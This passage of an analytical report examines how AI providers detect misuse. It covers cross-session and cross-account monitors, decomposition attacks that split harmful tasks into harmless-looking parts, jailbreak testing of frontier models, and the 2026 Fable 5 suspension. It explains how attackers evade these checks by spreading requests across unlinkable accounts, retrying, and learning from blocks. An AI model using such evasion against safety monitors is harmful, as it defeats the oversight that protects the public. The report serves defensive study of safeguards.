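Newer monitors differ in how they combine the turns. *THRD* (2026) checks the form of the conversation, how its topics change, and whether the requests progress toward a harmful goal. It also grades each answer, but only after the user has received it, and uses the grade at the next turn. The delay is reasonable when harm builds up slowly, but the grade comes too late if the answer supplied the last missing part.

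*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises monitors that reduce a whole conversation to one score. The weakness is clearest when that score is an average. If nine turns score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.135, which looks harmless.

Fable's classifiers already read the whole conversation, so a monitor of this kind would add little to them.

### The 2025 benchmark on covert misuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested checks that track a user across conversations. To get questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50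 biology questions remained. They also made a set on cybersecurity.

They define uplift as Δ = r_attack − r_weak, where r_attack is the share of questions the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model answers correctly alone. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly when the attacker asked directly, used the most successful of four ordinary jailbreaks, or split the question with the researchers' improved method.

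| Model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting had its largest advantage over the best ordinary jailbreak on GPT-5, which resisted those jailbreaks better than any other model. GPT-5's score rose from 1.3% when asked directly to 50.6% with splitting, but this overstates the uplift because the questions were multiple-choice and a weak model could get some right by guessing. These models are now old, but DecompBench has since found that splitting also works on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

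The researchers then tried to detect the attacks with Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier. When it judged one request at a time, it had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts of split questions, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Further training on attacks of the same kind raised this to 0.76.

Their simplest history-based check read a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked well when half of them were harmful, but an attacker could evade it by sending enough harmless requests to push the revealing ones outside that range. A better version selected the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400, regardless of age, and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the much larger Llama 3 70B, so a history-based check may need a more capable judge than a single-request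 check does.

Harmless requests mixed into the history still caused many more false positives. The check also assumed that the attacker kept using one account.

### What the record should hold

A request may look suspicious only in light of a later one, so a record of the most suspicious requests can leave out the ones that matter. *Magnet* instead records what the model has supplied. Experts first list the components of each attack they want to detect. After every session, a language model reads the answers and marks each component as supplied (1) or not (0). The user's inventory is V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ, where vⱼ is the list of marks from session j and ∨ means that a component counts as supplied if any session supplied it. The system flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen fraction of any attack's components.

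In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a check that judged each session separately. A check that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from using any history. Magnet's advantage was clearer when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one session's messages. The 20-message check's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

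Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down. Its published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct on a test set balanced between attacks and other activity. If one real user in 10,000 were an attacker, the same error rates would mean that only about one flag in 470 was correct. A provider should therefore respond to a flag with an extra check or a human review rather than an immediate suspension.

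*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches past requests for ones that serve the same goal as a new request, even if their subjects differ. Questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration may all come from one robotics project. A small model trained for this finds the related requests, and a larger one judges them together with the new request. When given five related requests, one version caught 76.5% of harmful requests, and 91.2% of its flags were correct.

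The search is less reliable when other people have made similar requests. In a collection of 50,000 real user requests, the top result belonged to the same task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each search. Liao and colleagues warn that such a system could combine unrelated requests into an apparently harmful task and block honest users.

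### Linking requests across accounts

If an attacker sends six requests from six accounts, a check that keeps a separate record for each account records only one request for each, and the odds in the earlier example stay at 3 to 9,999 every time. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) instead look for links in the content of the requests.

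Their monitor first gives each request an ordinary suspicion score. It then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, or a new request is suspicious in itself, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to block the request. About 99% of traffic never reaches that last step, so it takes almost no extra time.

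The researchers tested the monitor on a cyberattack in which an open-weight model divided the work among agents running GPT-5.2. They hid the attack in harmless traffic and compared the monitor with one that judged each conversation alone.

| Harmless traffic for each unit of attack traffic | Check | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
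| 10 | Grouped across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping requests helped and also caught attacks earlier. But interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations means interrupting 14,700 in every million. The researchers also found that grouping's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

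Six people then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. It caught repeated jailbreaks as well as divided tasks, because attackers reuse versions of the same trick even when they change accounts. Catching jailbreaks may be the monitor's more practical use, since a jailbreak that someone develops over hundreds of attempts leaves more evidence than six ordinary questions do.

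TwinGate uses no account data. Sun and colleagues trained a model to place parts of the same harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. The system blocks a request that falls too close to an earlier one. A second, untrained model helps it avoid blocking harmless repeats. On test data from a collection of 3.62 million requests, it caught more than 76% of harmful tasks and blocked under 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it first blocked a task between the second and third parts. These results look much better than the grouping monitor's, but in a later test with harder harmless requests, TwinGate did no better than a version of that monitor.

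### When the provider cannot link accounts

That later test appears in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, an August 2026 study that also proves a limit on what any such defence can do. The study assumes a well-informed provider, which sees the text, timing and account of every request and may even know exactly which part of a forbidden task each one supplies, but doesn't know who combines the answers. The attacker can use accounts that the provider can't connect, and combines the answers elsewhere.

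Suppose three accounts ask for parts A, B and C, one part each. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The provider's records would be identical either way, so any rule based on them must treat both cases alike.

The main theorem covers an attacker who tries each part once, in a service where honest users ask for the same parts and the provider can't distinguish their requests from the attacker's. The lowest attack success rate any defence can guarantee is

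ASR*(B) = max{0, 1 − B/D}.

B is the average number of honest requests for these parts that the provider blocks during one attack. D is the number of honest requests for the least-requested part of each protected task, summed over all the tasks.

Suppose a single protected task has three parts, and honest users send 20 requests for part A, 50 for B and 30 for C. Blocking any one part is enough to prevent the task from being completed, so the provider should block A, which has the fewest honest requests, and D is 20. The provider can block every request for A, or decide at random, once per attack, whether to block them all.

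| Chance of blocking part A | Attack succeeds | Honest requests blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 of 100 |
| 5% | 95% | 1 of 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 of 100 |
| 100% | 0% | 20 of 100 |

A provider that will tolerate blocking only 1% of these honest requests still lets the attack succeed 95% of the time.

The choice is much easier if honest users' requests come in recognisable groups. Suppose all 20 honest requests for A come from the account of one company that needs A every week, while the attacker uses a new account. The provider can block the first request for A from any unfamiliar account and let the company continue. This stops the attack and blocks at most one honest request. If the 20 honest requests come from 20 new accounts instead, the same rule blocks all of them. The requests are worded the same in both cases, so classifying their text more accurately would not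 help.

To test this, the researchers built 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that models refuse when someone asks for them whole. Completing the tasks takes 365 operation requests, each for one necessary piece of functionality. The researchers also made 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces and ran code to check that the answers supplied them. When the benign requests for each piece came from a stable group of users, an ideal defender could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of benign requests. When each benign user appeared under a new identity, the defender had to block 17.5% of them.

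Even in the favourable case of stable groups, retries raised attack success from zero on the first attempt to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen. The provider can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest user, but the attacker can see which requests get through. In a separate experiment, attackers who learned from this feedback succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who never changed their approach.

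The study then tested eight practical defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of the benign requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best defence within both limits, an adaptation of the 2025 monitor that follows a session, let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate and a version of the grouping monitor blocked nothing at the settings the researchers had chosen in advance. On 11 unfamiliar families of tasks, every defence within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. A defence given exact information about what each request supplied stopped every attack, but it blocked 22% of the matching benign requests in the main test.

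The test is demanding. The tasks are synthetic, and the researchers kept only those in which every part had at least ten benign equivalents. When they cut these to one per attack request, the best defence within the limits let about 40% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 84% after five. History-based checks may therefore work better when part of the task is something few honest people request, but nobody knows how many real attacks have such a part.

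The theorem covers only defences that work from the record of requests, so providers can still make new accounts expensive, limit retries or link accounts through identity documents and payments. All of these measures make the service less convenient or less private for honest users.

### Restricting a whole account

OpenAI already bases some safety checks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra on an account's history. If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky, OpenAI may run additional checks on all the account's requests to those models, on any subject. The additional checks end when recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has passed, but new risky requests can extend that period. OpenAI designed these checks to cover ChatGPT and Codex together, so work in one can slow down answers in the other.

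This response is fairly mild, which is appropriate when so many flags are likely to be wrong. The user can still get Sol's answer if it passes, or switch to the weaker Luna, and OpenAI says a notice does not mean that it has found a violation. But a high volume of risky-looking requests triggers the response, and that pattern fits many security professionals better than an attacker whose requests all look harmless. The response therefore seems more useful against repeated jailbreak attempts than against careful task splitting.

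OpenAI can respond more harshly to customers who use its specialist cyber models through the API, by temporarily cutting off access. If the customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person instead of the whole organisation.

Those identifiers matter because harmless requests from many employees can together look like one forbidden task. Suppose the task has six harmless-looking parts, and each employee of a company has a 1% chance of asking for any given part in a month, independently of the others. A single employee will almost never ask for all six, but the requests from an account shared by 500 employees have a 96% chance of including all six, since (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)⁶ ≈ 0.96. A tally kept for the whole account would therefore flag nearly every company of that size. Keeping a separate tally for each identifier solves this, although an attacker who controls the company's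 software could give each request a different identifier.

Restrictions are harder to appeal when a pattern of requests caused them. A user can explain one odd request fairly easily, but may not know which requests together triggered an account-wide check. OpenAI lets users rate an individual response as a mistake, but this does not immediately lift checks on the account. Someone who is repeatedly blocked has to contact support with details such as the time, the request ID and a description of the task.

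### Keeping the data

A provider can compare a user's requests only if it keeps them. When Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models in June 2026, it required that all prompts and answers be kept for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements, under which a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Consumer subscriptions already had a retention period. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

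CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the requirement had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it. Thirty-day retention remains the default, but Anthropic now lists zero data retention for Fable models alongside a set of measures it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

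Without stored conversations, a provider can't reread earlier requests when a later one makes them look suspicious, and a human reviewer can't examine the evidence behind a flag. The provider has to rely more on judging each request as it arrives. For customers of its specialist cyber models who have zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. It still limits their access if suspicious activity passes a threshold, so some history-based checks remain possible with zero data retention. A provider can keep a count of flags without keeping the text, but it can't tell from the count whether requests that look harmless separately serve a harmful purpose together.

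OpenAI is trying to narrow this gap. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a test of "Private Safety Processing", which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. If it works, customers could keep their data private and still be checked for misuse. Disputed flags will probably be hard to resolve, because a reviewer who receives only the signal has little evidence to examine.

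Retention mostly reduces the privacy of honest people. Their records may include medical questions, unreleased code or a client's legal problems, which a thief or a court order could expose. Deleting the text after 30 days limits that exposure, but also limits how far back investigators can look. A provider could keep a compact tally like Magnet's for longer, and it would reveal less about ordinary conversations. The tally would still be damaging to anyone it wrongly listed as having most of the components of an attack.

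Even a provider that kept a record of every request would see only those sent to its own service. If an attacker split a six-part task evenly among three companies, each would see only two parts. *Magnet* predicts that attacks will succeed more often when each part goes to the model least likely to object. No provider has a record of the parts that an attacker runs on a downloaded open-weight model. Companies could pool their records, but each would then learn what people had asked its competitors' models. The gap matters less when a task needs help that only one company's model can give, because every request for that help has to go through that company.

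## Testing the safeguard and responding when it is bypassed

Before releasing a router, a developer has to find out how much dangerous help an attacker could still get despite it. Undisguised requests are the easiest to test, but they reveal little about how well the router would stop a determined attacker. The table lists five things a full test should cover and what Anthropic reported about each when it launched Fable 5.

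| What to test | What the result shows | Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Whether the classifiers recognise open misuse | No progress on offensive cyber tasks |
| Deliberate evasion | How much time and skill a jailbreak takes | No universal jailbreak in a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours |
| Long agent tasks | Whether a jailbreak keeps working over many steps | No universal jailbreak, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one |
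| Divided tasks | Whether harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful result | No result announced |
| The whole system with fallback on | How much help the attacker gets from both models together | Cyber evaluations ran with fallback off |

### Fable 5's launch tests

Anthropic's cyber evaluations used four sets of tasks. In one, the model had to exploit the Firefox browser to run code of its own choosing. The others involved attacking open-source programs, reproducing known vulnerabilities and completing longer attack scenarios. The tests on open-source programs gave partial credit, from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking control of the program, so a finding that the model made no progress is stronger than a finding that it failed to finish.

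Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these evaluations, and Anthropic set Fable to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Blocking removes the second term of the earlier formula for the average remaining uplift, (1 − r)S + r(1 − q)W, which is the fallback model's contribution. The evaluations also understate how large the first term would be during an attack, because evasion would lower the catch rate r.

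Suppose again that S is 100, W is 30, and the fallback model's safeguards stop 90% of the harmful requests that reach it. In a test like Anthropic's, a classifier that catches 99% of open requests would leave 1 unit of uplift. If evasion cut the catch rate to 80% and fallback were on, about 22 units would remain, 20 of them from the strong model. Omitting evasion from the test is therefore more serious than omitting fallback, at least while the fallback model has good safeguards.

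Outside testers have measured the system with fallback on, though not for misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable answered itself and 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the benchmark when it worked alone. The diverted tasks may have been easier than average, but Opus may also have benefited from work that Fable had already done, which a test with fallback off can't detect.

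### What a thousand hours of attacks can show

Anthropic ran a bug bounty, offering to pay outsiders for weaknesses they found in Fable's classifiers. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, so narrower jailbreaks did not count.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, then finding none in T hours rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/T. If they find none in 1,000 hours, the limit is about one every 333 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers working 40 hours each, or 4,000 hours in total, would find about 12 in a week. The true rate could be far lower, but the bounty alone can't show that. Anthropic doesn't need the rate to be zero, because it aims only to make such jailbreaks take a lot of time and resources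 to find.

Two outside groups tested Fable against known jailbreaks. An Anthropic partner sent it single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none, and the partner rated its safeguards against such requests the strongest it had tested. 0DIN, a commercial bounty programme for AI jailbreaks, found that some older techniques still worked. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

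These results don't necessarily conflict, because 0DIN's collection may include different techniques or cover subjects other than cybersecurity. The fall from 130 to 11 is a clear improvement, although 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum because Fable's suspension cut its testing short. The number of working jailbreaks is also a poor measure of danger, because one that allows exploit development matters more than many that only allow rude jokes.

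### Keeping a jailbreak working

A serious cyberattack takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works once may be of little use. In one internal test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get Fable to complete a short offensive task. The attacker could restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in the live system.

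OpenAI argues in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that narrow jailbreaks are a smaller concern in cybersecurity because useful attacks take dozens to hundreds of turns. It expects the attacker's costs to grow exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak.

Whether safeguards that block only some turns can stop a long task depends on what happens after a block. Suppose each turn has a 97% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one failure ends the whole attempt, a task of 100 turns succeeds about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If the attacker can repeat failed turns, the task takes about 103 attempted turns on average. A realistic test therefore has to include retries and any account restrictions the provider would impose after repeated flags.

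The outside organisations that tested Fable had found no universal jailbreak for long agent tasks by launch, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. It is unclear how close AISI came, because its list of publications included no report on Fable's safeguards as of late October 2026.

### The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

More is public about AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards for Sol can stop an answer while the model is writing it, rather than automatically routing the request to a second model. Both designs depend on the same kind of classifier, so a jailbreak that evades it would defeat either one.

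According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often developing them in only hours. Some worked on long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

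Unlike a real attacker, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI system that checks suspicious content, and it learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The hours it needed are therefore a poor estimate of how long a criminal would take. The results also don't show that Sol's safeguards are weaker than Fable's, because AISI and the bounty hunters may have had very different access.

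The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in an earlier test, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Testing an earlier version can't establish that the public version is safe.

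These times are still an improvement on the recent past. At the end of 2025, Xander Davies of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, which suggests that the improvement came from deliberate work on safeguards.

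OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip. It tried the best one on CyberGym, the set of tests on known vulnerabilities that Anthropic also used.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards blocking, before the fix | 10.0% |
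| Jailbreak, safeguards blocking, after the fix | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, unlike the disguises that made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate in earlier research. The last row shows that OpenAI stopped this attack, but not how the system would handle the next one. AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI fixed the old ones, so a developer should test each fix with attacks that weren't used to design it.

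OpenAI also tested its monitoring system on difficult examples, some invented and some taken from real traffic. The system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It therefore missed about one in five of the difficult cybersecurity cases, which leaves those to the model's own refusals and later investigation.

### How a jailbreak report took Fable offline

The first major report of a bypass on Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Within days, Amazon's researchers found the technique described earlier, which got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

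*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials that had been arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency believed Fable's guardrails could be stripped away.

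On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or transfer it within the United States, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

The controls covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the country, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

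Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also asked eight models to write the exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

On June 26, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Fable came back on July 1. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

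### What the two sides disputed

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the technique had unlocked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said the company had seen the technique identify a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

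Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, sided with Anthropic. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the researchers' requests as ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence on whether the safeguard was bypassed because, by Moussouris's account, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report.

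Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence about what the technique unlocked, and it favours the company. But it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and the NSA may have considered evidence that remains secret. Anthropic also says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government later lifted the controls after a fix aimed at one technique, which suggests that it no longer believed Fable's guardrails could be bypassed entirely. The fix may not have been the only reason, because Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing.

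The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded to the warning. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

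Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable knowing that a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had said so publicly at launch. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. If a possible jailbreak were enough to stop a release, no developer could release a powerful model, because nobody knows how to rule jailbreaks out. Officials would have had a stronger case if they had shown that this jailbreak gave attackers something new.

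Some critics doubted the government's motives or its legal authority. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether security concerns were really behind the decision. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress had not designed the powers behind the order for AI systems that people use over the internet.

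Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make Fable worse for defenders. The fix did make it worse for them, since programmers got more false positives. Whether it meaningfully fixed the behaviour depends on what it was meant to achieve. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but a user may still be able to get the same help by other means, and the 99% figure doesn't measure that. In July, Moussouris was still objecting to guardrails that "shoot down defenders" while adversaries continued to improve.

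### A draft scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no real severity) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

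An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

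If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the initial level if the formula underestimates the danger, for instance because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but can never lower it. The ban on lowering it keeps a developer from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to reduce it.

Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment, as the earlier Log4Shell example shows. A jailbreak that led a model to that flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have received a serious rating. Today the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even though the model would have done the same thing.

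A rating can therefore become outdated. A jailbreak becomes less serious as other tools improve, but it may become more serious again if it also works on the developer's next, more capable model. A developer should repeat the assessment whenever other tools or its own models change.

### Scoring the Amazon case

Under the draft scale, the Amazon jailbreak appears to be CJS-0. This score and the judgements in the table are the writer's unofficial reading of the public evidence.

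| Axis | Reading of the Amazon case |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration |
| Breadth | Moderate, because the technique worked on several flaws but mainly for one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate, because turning the output into test scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | High once the technique became public |

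The first row decides the result because scoring stops when capability gain is zero. Without that rule, the other three axes could have raised the level of a jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability. The rule is sensible, but it makes the whole rating depend on how well the assessor measures capability gain.

The capability gain is uncertain here. Amazon's researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, and Anthropic then found that weaker models could find the same ones, so the technique gave no advantage on Amazon's examples. This check can't show whether the technique would have worked on a difficult, undiscovered flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. If it would have, capability gain would be above zero and the other three axes would count. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. An independent test on harder code would be the best way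 to check that claim.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Amazon told Anthropic about its finding, but within days the matter reached the Treasury secretary. The government acted before the two sides had agreed on the facts. Software companies have handled similar disputes for decades through vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards.

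After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

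OpenAI has a rapid response team and says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again. A retest should include ordinary requests as well as attacks. Anthropic did not report how many additional harmless coding requests its June classifier flagged, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth the inconvenience to programmers.

Suspending the model is the most drastic response. It stops every attack through that model, but it also cuts off all of the model's honest users, as the June suspension did for nearly three weeks. Suspension is hard to justify when a jailbreak only unlocks help that is already available from weaker models. It would be reasonable for a universal jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level exploit development and had no quick fix, especially if attackers were already using it.

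### When the developer grades its own failures

Anthropic decides what its classifiers should block, judges whether someone has bypassed them, and measures how much the bypass matters. It also has a large financial interest in the answers, since investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that a security researcher claimed in launch week to have broken through Fable's safety controls, and that Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers. The distinction is legitimate, because a model can produce something objectionable on a subject the classifiers don't cover. But because Anthropic decides which subjects they cover, it can also dismiss an embarrassing result by saying they were never meant to block it.

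The draft severity scale reduces this problem only a little. The floor stops a developer from lowering the final rating, but the developer may still choose the scores behind it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment. Drafting the scale with other companies helps, although Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and the company whose report caused the dispute.

The government was not a neutral judge in June either. It had been fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and it imposed the controls without publishing its evidence. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would require someone outside both the company and the White House to repeat the important measurements.

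AISI can do some of this work, and its results on Sol show why it is valuable. OpenAI published findings unflattering to its own safeguards, including AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow. Such testing is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the safeguards, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 AISI did not get to test Anthropic's 5.1 models before release. Three months earlier, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.
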